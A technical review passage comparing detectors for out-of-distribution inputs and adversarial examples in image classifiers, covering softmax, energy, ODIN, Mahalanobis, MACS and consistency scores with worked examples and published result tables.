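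One test gave images of dogs to a ResNet-18 trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. Training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the features of the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Logit scores also make errors on normal inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network's uncertainty about them is justified. Logit scores distinguished these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

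To estimate the best that any feature score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both normal and OOD images. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's error was still over 5% on a difficult ImageNet benchmark. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because the test covers only linear classifiers on one layer. A non-linear score, or one that uses earlier layers, might find differences that the linear classifier missed.

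They extend the objection to density models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

while a density model estimates only the denominator. Suppose normal inputs are numbers with mean 0, OOD inputs are numbers with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal inputs flags −2 as readily as 2, although −2 is almost certainly normal, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean of the normal data far below zero describes the data terribly but ranks inputs by size, which gives 0.92. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with the features of an ImageNet network, where making the density model fit the normal data worse made it a better detector.

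The objection shows convincingly that these scores are proxies, and that a better classifier or density model needn't be a better detector. But the ratio can't replace them, because nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$ when the inputs could be anything. Any method must either use a proxy or assume something about what OOD inputs will look like. A proxy may also be closer to what users need. They mostly want to know whether the classifier's answer is wrong, and a dog misclassified as a cat with high confidence is a problem whichever distribution the picture came from.

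A detector's decision doesn't establish whether an adversarial example is out of distribution (OOD). If a perturbed cat image has typical dog features and a confident prediction, the detector may accept it even if it is OOD. Nor does flagging the image prove that it is OOD, since a rare but genuine photograph could get the same score. Defenders can run a known attack to produce samples from $p_{\text{out}}$, which is impossible for OOD inputs in general, but the attacker can then change the attack.

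### One image or many

Strictly speaking, a distribution belongs to a source of images, not to a single image. In that sense, the output of an attack is always out of distribution, because an attacker's program is a different source from a camera. This is true even if a camera could have produced the same pixels, but it doesn't help someone who has only the pixels tell whether an image came from an attack.

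A collection of attacked images is much easier to recognise than any one of them. Suppose a detection score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and an attack raises the mean to 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of clean images then flags only 13% of attacked ones. But the average score of 100 attacked images will typically be about 0.5, five standard errors above the clean average, so the collection as a whole is almost certainly abnormal.

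Song and colleagues distinguish between testing a single image, which is all their $p$-value needs, and testing a large number of suspicious images, which an earlier statistical test by Grosse and colleagues requires. The same distinction applies to the spheres. Each attacked point there has the same density as any other, but attacks on the ellipsoid network all shift length onto the axes where $\alpha_i$ is too large, so a large enough sample would show the excess. Someone who already knew which axes to check could also find a single point suspicious, but they could correct the classifier instead.

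## Detection scores used for both kinds of input

Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a detection score from an already trained classifier without changing its weights. The score can come from the classifier's output, its internal activations, or how its output responds to a small change in the input. None of these calculations requires knowing why an input is unusual, so researchers can try the same score on adversarial examples and OOD inputs.

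### Scores from the output

The largest softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed for OOD inputs, can also detect a network's ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, it separated correctly classified test images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.93, although the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 80%. The score was much weaker when the data changed only a little. A network trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech was on average 93% confident about words from weblogs, and the AUROC was 0.61.

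Adversarial examples are harder to detect with these scores than out-of-distribution inputs. An attacker raises the probability of a wrong class, and an attack that continues after the predicted class has changed also raises the detection score.

The softmax function ignores the overall level of the logits. For the cat-and-dog classifier, logits of 2 and 0 give a cat probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. It is the negative of a quantity called the energy, $E(x)$:

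$$-E(x) = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The score is 2.13 for the first pair of logits and 12.13 for the second. It is always close to the largest logit or slightly above it, unless many logits are nearly tied. It is also related to the softmax score by

$$\log \max_i p_i = \max_i z_i - \big(-E(x)\big)$$

Normal images tend to have both a larger top logit and a larger $-E(x)$, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between normal and OOD images. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

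With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, switching from the softmax score to the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network lowered the average share of OOD inputs accepted from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 and fell on two of the six OOD sets, so much of the improvement was specific to that threshold.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the data. Training doesn't guarantee this, because adding 10 to every logit for an image raises its energy score by 10 without changing its probabilities or cross-entropy loss. The level of the logits is informative only because trained networks happen to give normal images larger logits. The score also doesn't solve the problem of inputs far from the training data, because it rises with the largest logit.

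*TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy score. It first subtracts each class's average logit on normal images, because some classes get high logits on almost every image. It then combines the energy score with probes of the decision boundary and a test of whether the prediction stays consistent when the image is transformed.

### Scores from changes to the input

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, makes two changes to the softmax score. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, typically 1,000:

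$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At this temperature every probability is close to $1/K$, but only the ranking of the images matters for detection, and that now depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of 10 for cat, 8 for dog and 0 for truck, and an unfamiliar picture has logits of 6, 3 and 3. The ordinary softmax scores are 0.88 and 0.91, so the unfamiliar picture looks more normal. With $T = 1{,}000$, the scores are 0.3347 and 0.3340, which reverses the order. The cat's high dog logit lowers its ordinary score, while its low truck logit barely raises it. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real logits. A photograph of a dog had a high logit for cat and low ones for vehicles, while the lower logits of an OOD picture were close together.

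*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a high softmax temperature as turning the softmax score back into a function of the logits. It distinguishes this from calibration, which uses a much lower temperature to make the probabilities match the network's accuracy.

ODIN also takes a small step in the input before computing the score:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

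This is FGSM turned around, since it raises the network's confidence in whatever class it already predicts. To a first approximation, $\log S$ rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\|_1$$

CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same score, so ODIN's perturbation step raised the CIFAR-10 scores more and widened the gap between the two groups. The sum of absolute gradient entries also determines how much FGSM can raise the loss in a nearly linear network. ODIN therefore uses sensitivity to small input changes as evidence that an image is normal, although the same sensitivity makes the image easier to attack.

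With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the share of cropped TinyImageNet images that passed as normal from 34.7% to 4.3%. (TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.) ODIN helped much less when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and tested it on the other 20. ODIN reduced the share of images from those 20 classes that passed as normal only slightly, from 84.1% to 81.1%.

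Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature $T$ and perturbation size $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 of its images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives each OOD set its own value of $\varepsilon$. A real deployment would have no such images. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seems not to matter, but Lee and colleagues later found that ODIN did much worse when tuned on adversarial examples.

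A different approach measures how far an input would have to move to change the answer. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use counterfactuals, which are minimally changed inputs that the network puts in a different class. (An adversarial example is a counterfactual that an attacker has found on purpose.) To save time, they search among the features, meaning the activations of the last layer before the logits. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $f_c$ is its counterfactual for class $c$, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\bar f$ is the average feature vector of the training data, the score is

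$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq \hat y}\frac{\|f_c - f(x)\|_2}{\|f(x)-\bar f\|_2}$$

The detector flags inputs with a low score, on the assumption that networks place unfamiliar inputs closer to decision boundaries than familiar ones.

This score has more in common with ODIN than its description suggests. The logits are a linear function of the features, so the exact distance from $f(x)$ to the surface where class $c$ ties with the predicted class is

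$$\frac{z_{\hat y} - z_c}{\|w_{\hat y} - w_c\|_2}$$

where $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$. Averaging these distances means averaging the same logit gaps that ODIN uses at high temperature, but with each gap divided by the length of a weight difference. In practice, Stoica and colleagues estimate the distances more coarsely. Both of their search methods build counterfactuals from training images that the network puts in other classes. These usually lie well beyond the boundary, so the score also depends on where the training data happen to be.

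Each of the following figures is an average over four OOD sets.

| Training data | AUROC, counterfactual distance | Best AUROC among eight other methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.935 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.971 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.926 | 0.902 |

The CIFAR-100 result is surprising because this method did better with a hundred classes than with ten, while all eight of the others did worse. Stoica and colleagues suggest that averaging over more boundaries makes the score more accurate. Two of their own results are evidence against this explanation. The advantage on ImageNet-200 was small despite its 200 classes, and using only 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes in the average barely changed the error rate.

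The score was tested only on OOD inputs. An adversarial example that stops just past a decision boundary is very close to its original class, but on CIFAR-100 that distance is only one of the 99 that the score averages. An example that goes much further past the boundary may not be close to any other class.

### Density and neighbours in feature space

Instead of asking how sure a network is, a detector can ask whether its features look like those of the training images. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) proposed this for adversarial examples, using a kernel density in the last hidden layer. If $X_c$ is the set of training images of the predicted class $c$, the score is

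$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_i\in X_c} k_\sigma(x_i, x), \qquad k_\sigma(x_i,x) \propto e^{-\|f(x_i)-f(x)\|_2^2/\sigma^2}$$

With a bandwidth $\sigma$ of 1, a training image at a distance of 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at a distance of 3 contributes 0.0001. The score is therefore high only if the input is close to training images of its predicted class. If a network classifies a perturbed image of a cat as a dog, the sum is over training images of dogs.

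*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the method assumes adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. A second score covers examples that lie close to the manifold but in a region where the network is unsure. It measures how much the output varies when the network is run many times with random units switched off. Together, the two scores reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 in some of the 2017 tests.

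Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours in order, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

(The supplement to the 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues omits the inverse.) A point at the end of a row of evenly spaced data, with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, has an LID of 1.7, a rough estimate of the true value of 1. Moving the point 10 units sideways from the row changes the distances to 10.0, 10.2, 10.4 and 10.8 and raises the LID to 26, because all the neighbours are now about equally far away, as they would be in a space with many dimensions. A high LID can therefore indicate that an input has left the manifold.

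The nearest-neighbour score is simpler still. It is just the distance from an input's features to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training data.

All three scores use Euclidean distance, which treats every direction in feature space alike. But features can vary much more in some directions than in others, so a distance that is ordinary in one direction can be very unusual in another.

### The Mahalanobis score

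The method of Lee and colleagues from 2018 takes this difference into account. It starts by computing the average feature vector of each class from the $N_c$ training images of that class, and one covariance matrix that all the classes share:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

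The covariance matrix describes how much images typically differ from their own class average in each direction. The score of a new input is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

$$M(x) = \max_c\, -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose there are only two features. One class has its average at the origin, and the features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Two inputs lie at $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, both at a Euclidean distance of 3. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

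$$\frac{3^2}{4} = 2.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3^2}{0.25} = 36$$

The first input is 1.5 standard deviations from the average and the second is 6. If the features are normally distributed, about a third of the class lies further out than the first input, but only about one member in 66 million lies further out than the second.

Lee and colleagues justify the score through Gaussian discriminant analysis, an older way of building a classifier. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each class. Suppose all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, and class $c$ makes up a fraction $\beta_c$ of the data. Then

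$$P(y=c\mid f) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\!\big(\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log\beta_k\big)}$$

This is a softmax over linear functions of the features, like the last layer of a neural network. The weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and the remaining terms are the bias. Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of an ordinary softmax classifier might follow normal distributions with a shared covariance. To support this, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average in Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of the softmax layer.

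However, a softmax does not imply normal distributions with a shared covariance, because many other distributions also lead to one. The derivation also loses a term that matters for detection. The squared distance contains $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$, which is the same for every class and therefore cancels out of the class probabilities, but not out of $M(x)$. If the two-feature example has a second, equally common class with its average at $(6, 0)$, an input at $(0, 3)$ gets the same class probabilities as one at the origin (98.9% for the first class), but its score is −36 instead of 0. The Mahalanobis score can therefore detect changes that don't affect the class probabilities.

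Two additions complete the method. One is an input step like ODIN's, but in the direction that raises the Mahalanobis score:

$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

The other is to use several layers. The method computes class averages and a covariance matrix at the end of each block of the network, after averaging each channel over the image to keep the vectors short. For a new input, it goes through the layers one at a time. At each layer it finds the nearest class, takes the input step, and computes the score $M_\ell$ of the altered image. The final score is a weighted sum,

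$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

with weights $\alpha_\ell$ that come from logistic regression on examples of normal and abnormal inputs. Layers that don't help get weights near zero.

### The results of 2018

The main test used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers from SVHN as the OOD inputs. The table gives the share of SVHN images that each version detected as OOD when the threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

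| Method | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 32.47% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.51% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with input step | 92.26% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.45% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42% | 0.991 |

The distance alone did better than the softmax score but much worse than ODIN. The two additions raised the figure from 55% to 96%, but Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of both on 1,000 SVHN images. The final figure therefore measures how well the method detects a kind of input it was tuned on.

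For adversarial examples, they used 10% of the test images to fit the detectors and the rest to evaluate them. The table gives the AUROC for the same ResNet and three attacks. In each pair of rows, the first row gives results for a detector fitted on the attack it would face, and the second for one fitted only on FGSM images. The kernel density detector here also uses the largest softmax probability.

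| Attack | Fitted on | Kernel density | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step FGSM | Same attack | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Many-step FGSM | FGSM | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | Same attack | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| DeepFool | FGSM | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Same attack | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The largest improvement over LID was on Carlini-Wagner attacks, where the AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.958. (The paper's introduction presents nearly the same numbers as true negative rates, but they match the AUROC in its results table.) The Mahalanobis detector also kept most of its performance when FGSM was the only attack in its training data, except on DeepFool. The kernel density detector had an AUROC of 0.16 on many-step FGSM, which means that it usually rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones, probably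 because many steps push an image deep into its new class. None of the attacks were designed to evade the detector.

### One recipe, separate detectors

The method is "unified" in that Lee and colleagues used the same formulas for OOD inputs and adversarial examples, but they fitted the layer weights separately for each task, and in the main results for each OOD set and each attack. The detector for house numbers therefore has different weights from the one for DeepFool. The differences matter because the most useful layer varies. On a DenseNet, earlier layers often gave better scores than the last one for TinyImageNet, LSUN (photographs of scenes) and DeepFool images.

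A deployed system needs one set of weights. The closest example in the 2018 paper is a detector tuned only on normal images and FGSM images. Anyone can generate FGSM images without knowing what OOD inputs will look like. The table shows the share of OOD images this detector caught on a ResNet, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Tuned on the same OOD set | Tuned on FGSM only |
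|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

Tuning on FGSM worked well for two of the three CIFAR-10 tests, but on CIFAR-100 the detector missed more than half of the house-number images. ODIN did even worse under the same conditions, catching 12.2% of them, fewer than the plain softmax score's 20.3%.

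Lee and colleagues write that their detector, tuned without any OOD images, outperforms ODIN tuned with them. Measured by the share of OOD images caught, this is true for 15 of the 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD set they tested. The three exceptions all use images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. FGSM images are evidently a reasonable substitute for some OOD inputs and a poor one for others, and someone who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will be can't tell which.

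### Why the score works

The assumption that all classes share one covariance is doubtful. In a small MNIST network with two final features, the classes spread out from the centre like the spokes of a wheel, so each class varies in a different direction. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) asked why the Mahalanobis score does well anyway.

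They rewrote the squared distance in terms of the principal directions of the features:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the input's displacement from the class average along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of normal images in that direction. This form allows the distance to be computed using only some of the directions. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 512 final features, Kamoi and Kobayashi separated the nine directions with the most variance, which account for about 70% of the total, from the other 503.

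| Directions used | Accuracy of a linear classifier | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The nine directions are enough for classification, and the remaining ones are enough for detection. Nine is a natural place to divide the features because the averages of ten classes can differ in at most nine dimensions, though Kamoi and Kobayashi call the number arbitrary. House numbers and FGSM images both vary more than normal images along directions in which normal images hardly vary. Dividing by a small $\lambda_i$ magnifies this difference, as it did for the point at $(0, 3)$. Euclidean distance doesn't magnify it, and its AUROC was only 0.893.

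If the score depends so little on what separates the classes, it should work without class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a "marginal" version that fits a single normal distribution to all the training features and measures the distance from their overall average. Its AUROC against SVHN matched the original's, at 0.939 on the last layer and 0.991 with the input step and several layers. The two versions were usually close on adversarial examples, but on a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the marginal version's AUROC for DeepFool was 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the original.

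This contradicts Lee and colleagues' explanation that the score works because it reflects the same distributions as the softmax classifier. It fits Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account much better, because the Mahalanobis score gives the most weight to directions in which the training data barely vary, although the score uses feature space and their account concerns pixel space.

If ODIN relies on the classifier's confidence and the Mahalanobis score relies on other information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN as another input to the logistic regression and fitted the weights on SVHN. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet tested on TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 0.83 for ODIN, 0.89 for the marginal score and 0.96 for the combination. The combination was less reliable on unseen attacks, as expected if attacks manipulate confidence directly.

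Their experiments also confirm that the layer weights depend heavily on the tuning data. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the original Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on both TinyImageNet and LSUN when they fitted its weights on the same dataset they tested it on. With weights fitted on SVHN, its AUROC was 0.58 on TinyImageNet and 0.43 on LSUN. So even a detector tuned on OOD images can do badly on a different set of them. The marginal version did better here, at 0.85 and 0.77, and adding ODIN to it made the results worse.

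### Comparing layers without fitted weights

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, avoid fitting weights on abnormal inputs. Their method, MACS, checks whether a network's layers support its answer in the way they usually do for that class. It prepares each layer as follows, using only the training data:

1. Compress the layer's input to a short vector by keeping the directions that the layer's weights amplify most.
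2. Group the vectors of all the training images into clusters.
3. Record what share of the images in each cluster belongs to each class.

For a new image, the method finds how strongly its vector belongs to each cluster and averages the recorded class shares accordingly. This gives one set of class probabilities per layer. Stacking them side by side gives a table $G$ with a row for each class and a column for each layer. The method compares $G$ with a typical table $P$ for the predicted class, built from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

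$$s = \frac{\sum_{c,\ell} P_{c\ell}\,G_{c\ell}}{\|P\|_F\,\|G\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier has two layers, and images of dogs typically get a dog probability of 0.7 at the first layer and 0.9 at the second. A new dog image with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95 has a score of 0.998. A perturbed cat image might get dog probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. Its score is 0.83, even though its probability at the second layer is typical for a dog.

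Capelli and colleagues tested the score on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for the transformer. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs. Feature squeezing is used here as a detector that compares the network's output before and after squeezing the image. The last two columns show the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, first with weights fitted on the same kind of abnormal input as in the test, then with weights fitted on the other OOD set or the other attacks.

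| Abnormal input | MACS | Largest softmax probability | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis, same kind | Mahalanobis, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.56 | not tested |
| Places365 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Many-step FGSM | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| PGD | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
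| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| DeepFool | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

MACS is seldom the best in any row, but it never falls below 0.85. The softmax score is better at catching ordinary mistakes but close to useless against many-step FGSM and PGD, because in these tests those attacks continued until the network was confident in the wrong answer. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool made the wrong class only slightly more probable than the right one, so the network's low confidence made them detectable.

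The weighting problem is most extreme for the Mahalanobis detector on Places365. With weights fitted on SVHN, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.03, so it scored nearly every scene as more normal than nearly every CIFAR-100 image.

MACS did less well on the convolutional network, where its AUROC was 0.78 for many-step FGSM and 0.79 for PGD, compared with 0.89 and 0.91 for feature squeezing. But MACS was much faster. It added about three times the network's own running time, while the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which has to compute gradients, added about 25 times and feature squeezing about 290 times.

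The kind of abnormal input a deployed detector will receive isn't known in advance, so Capelli and colleagues also tested each method with one fixed threshold, set to accept 95% of the images that the network classified correctly. On the transformer, MACS accepted 34% of house numbers, 40% of scenes, 23% to 53% of adversarial examples depending on the attack, and 55% of ordinary images that the network misclassified. It also accepted 81% of images with the mildest level of blur, noise and other corruptions, though the network may still classify many of those correctly. MACS accepted 53% of abnormal inputs when averaged over the OOD sets, attacks and corruption levels, compared with 57% for feature squeezing and 60% for the softmax score.

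## Whether one detector can catch both

A unified detector has to score both out-of-distribution and adversarial images as less normal than ordinary ones. How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows. An attack aimed only at the classifier doesn't control the detection score, so the detector may happen to flag it. An attacker who also knows the detector can search for a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the detection score normal.

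### Attacks that ignore the detector

The simplest test is to give attacked images to detectors designed for OOD inputs. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, using 16 post-hoc detectors from OpenOOD, a public benchmark. They attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. PGD and FGSM had a max-norm budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool had no fixed budget, and masked PGD changed a small patch without limit, which left a visible change. PGD and DeepFool almost always succeeded, but FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 network only 59% of the time.

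The table gives the AUROC of six of the detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class.

| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
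| ODIN | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06 on PGD, so they nearly always rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Only the two Mahalanobis scores did well. Lorenz and colleagues write that both partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD, but in their results the original version was near chance on FGSM and the relative version was near chance on masked PGD. No detector had an AUROC above 0.65 on DeepFool.

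The contrast was smaller on CIFAR-10, but the best detector for each attack was a poor choice for the other. The Mahalanobis score had the best AUROC on PGD, at 0.84, but it accepted 48% of the attacked images when its threshold accepted 95% of clean ones. The plain softmax probability had the best AUROC on DeepFool, at 0.87, but its AUROC on PGD was only 0.44.

### Why confidence points the wrong way

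*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, October 2026) shows how confidence fails as the attack gets stronger. Kalita and Singh wrote down their main predictions, then tested several scores on 14 public CIFAR-10 networks, using PGD images, house numbers from SVHN and photographs from CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from clean CIFAR-10 images.

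| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.889 | 0.853 | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency, six changes | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
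| Feature drift | 0.768 | 0.811 | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

PGD makes the network confident in the wrong class, and a larger budget strengthens the effect. On the strongest attack, a detector that flags the least confident images has an AUROC of 0.023, so one that flagged the most confident images would have an AUROC of 0.977. But its AUROC on house numbers would be 0.11, because the network is less confident about them than about clean images.

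Attacked images and house numbers have confidences on opposite sides of those of clean images, so a single threshold can separate only one of the two groups from the clean images. A detector could use two thresholds and flag confidence that is either too low or too high. This would catch strong PGD, but not an attack that stops when the confidence is typical of clean images.

### Consistency under small changes

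The last three rows of the table use a different idea, that making a further slight change to an attacked image may reveal the attack. Kalita and Singh make six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2°, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of these changes that leave the predicted class the same, and 1 minus the average change in the network's confidence. Feature drift instead measures how far the changes move the activations in the last hidden layer.

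It isn't obvious that consistency should add anything to confidence. Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$ in the logits, and a mild change moves the logits by the vector $\Delta$. For another class to catch up, the predicted class's logit must fall and the rival's must rise by at least $\gamma$ between them. Two numbers that add up to $\gamma$ have squares that add up to at least $\gamma^2/2$, so a change of class requires

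$$\gamma \le \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

With a margin of 3, for example, the logits must move by at least 2.12 for the prediction to flip. So the images whose predictions flip are mostly those with small margins, and the network's confidence already identifies them. Consistency can add information only if correctly and incorrectly classified images with the same logits tend to respond differently to the changes.

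Kalita and Singh grouped clean images by margin in 84 runs with other networks and found that, within a group, the size of the logit movement predicted errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.515). The consistency score was also worse than softmax confidence at finding ordinary mistakes in every family of networks they tested.

Under attack, the network's logits favor a wrong class by a comfortable margin, but the prediction depends on a fine pattern that blurring or compression partly destroys. As Kalita and Singh had predicted, the consistency score beat softmax confidence in all 42 of their runs at every budget.

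Still, no score in their table is best at everything. Feature drift is best at all three attack budgets, but it does worse than plain softmax confidence on SVHN. The noise change alone is best on SVHN but nearly useless on strong PGD. Feature drift would be a reasonable single choice when the type of input isn't known in advance, because its worst result is higher than any other score's worst result, though at 0.77 it is still weak.

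### Combining scores and training on attacks

If scores fail on different inputs, combining them might give a detector that fails less badly. *TriScore* gives the most weight to whichever of its three parts is most unusual for a given image. Across ten attacks not designed to evade it, its average AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.72 on four ImageNet networks, and on each network it outperformed all 15 other detectors.

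These gains are small, and the competing detectors were weak. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, TriScore flagged only 6% to 13% of attacked ones. A combination of three older scores, including a nearest-neighbour search of the training data, did slightly better on average than TriScore (0.67 against 0.66), which suggests that much of the benefit comes from combining scores rather than from the particular scores TriScore uses.

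TriScore was also mediocre on ordinary OOD inputs, where seven of the 15 other detectors had a higher AUROC. The best of them, CADRef, compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class. It averaged 0.87 on OOD inputs, compared with 0.83 for TriScore, but only 0.59 on attacked images, compared with TriScore's 0.66. Lorenz and colleagues observe more generally that detectors tend to do well on attacks or on natural shifts but rarely on both.

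Much higher figures come from detectors that train on attacked images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built one for CLIP. Their detector measures an image's similarity to a fixed set of general text prompts in seven categories. It reduces these similarities to 43 numbers, which describe, among other things:

- how strongly the image matches each category
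- whether closely related prompts get similar responses
- how far the responses are from those of clean images
- how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred

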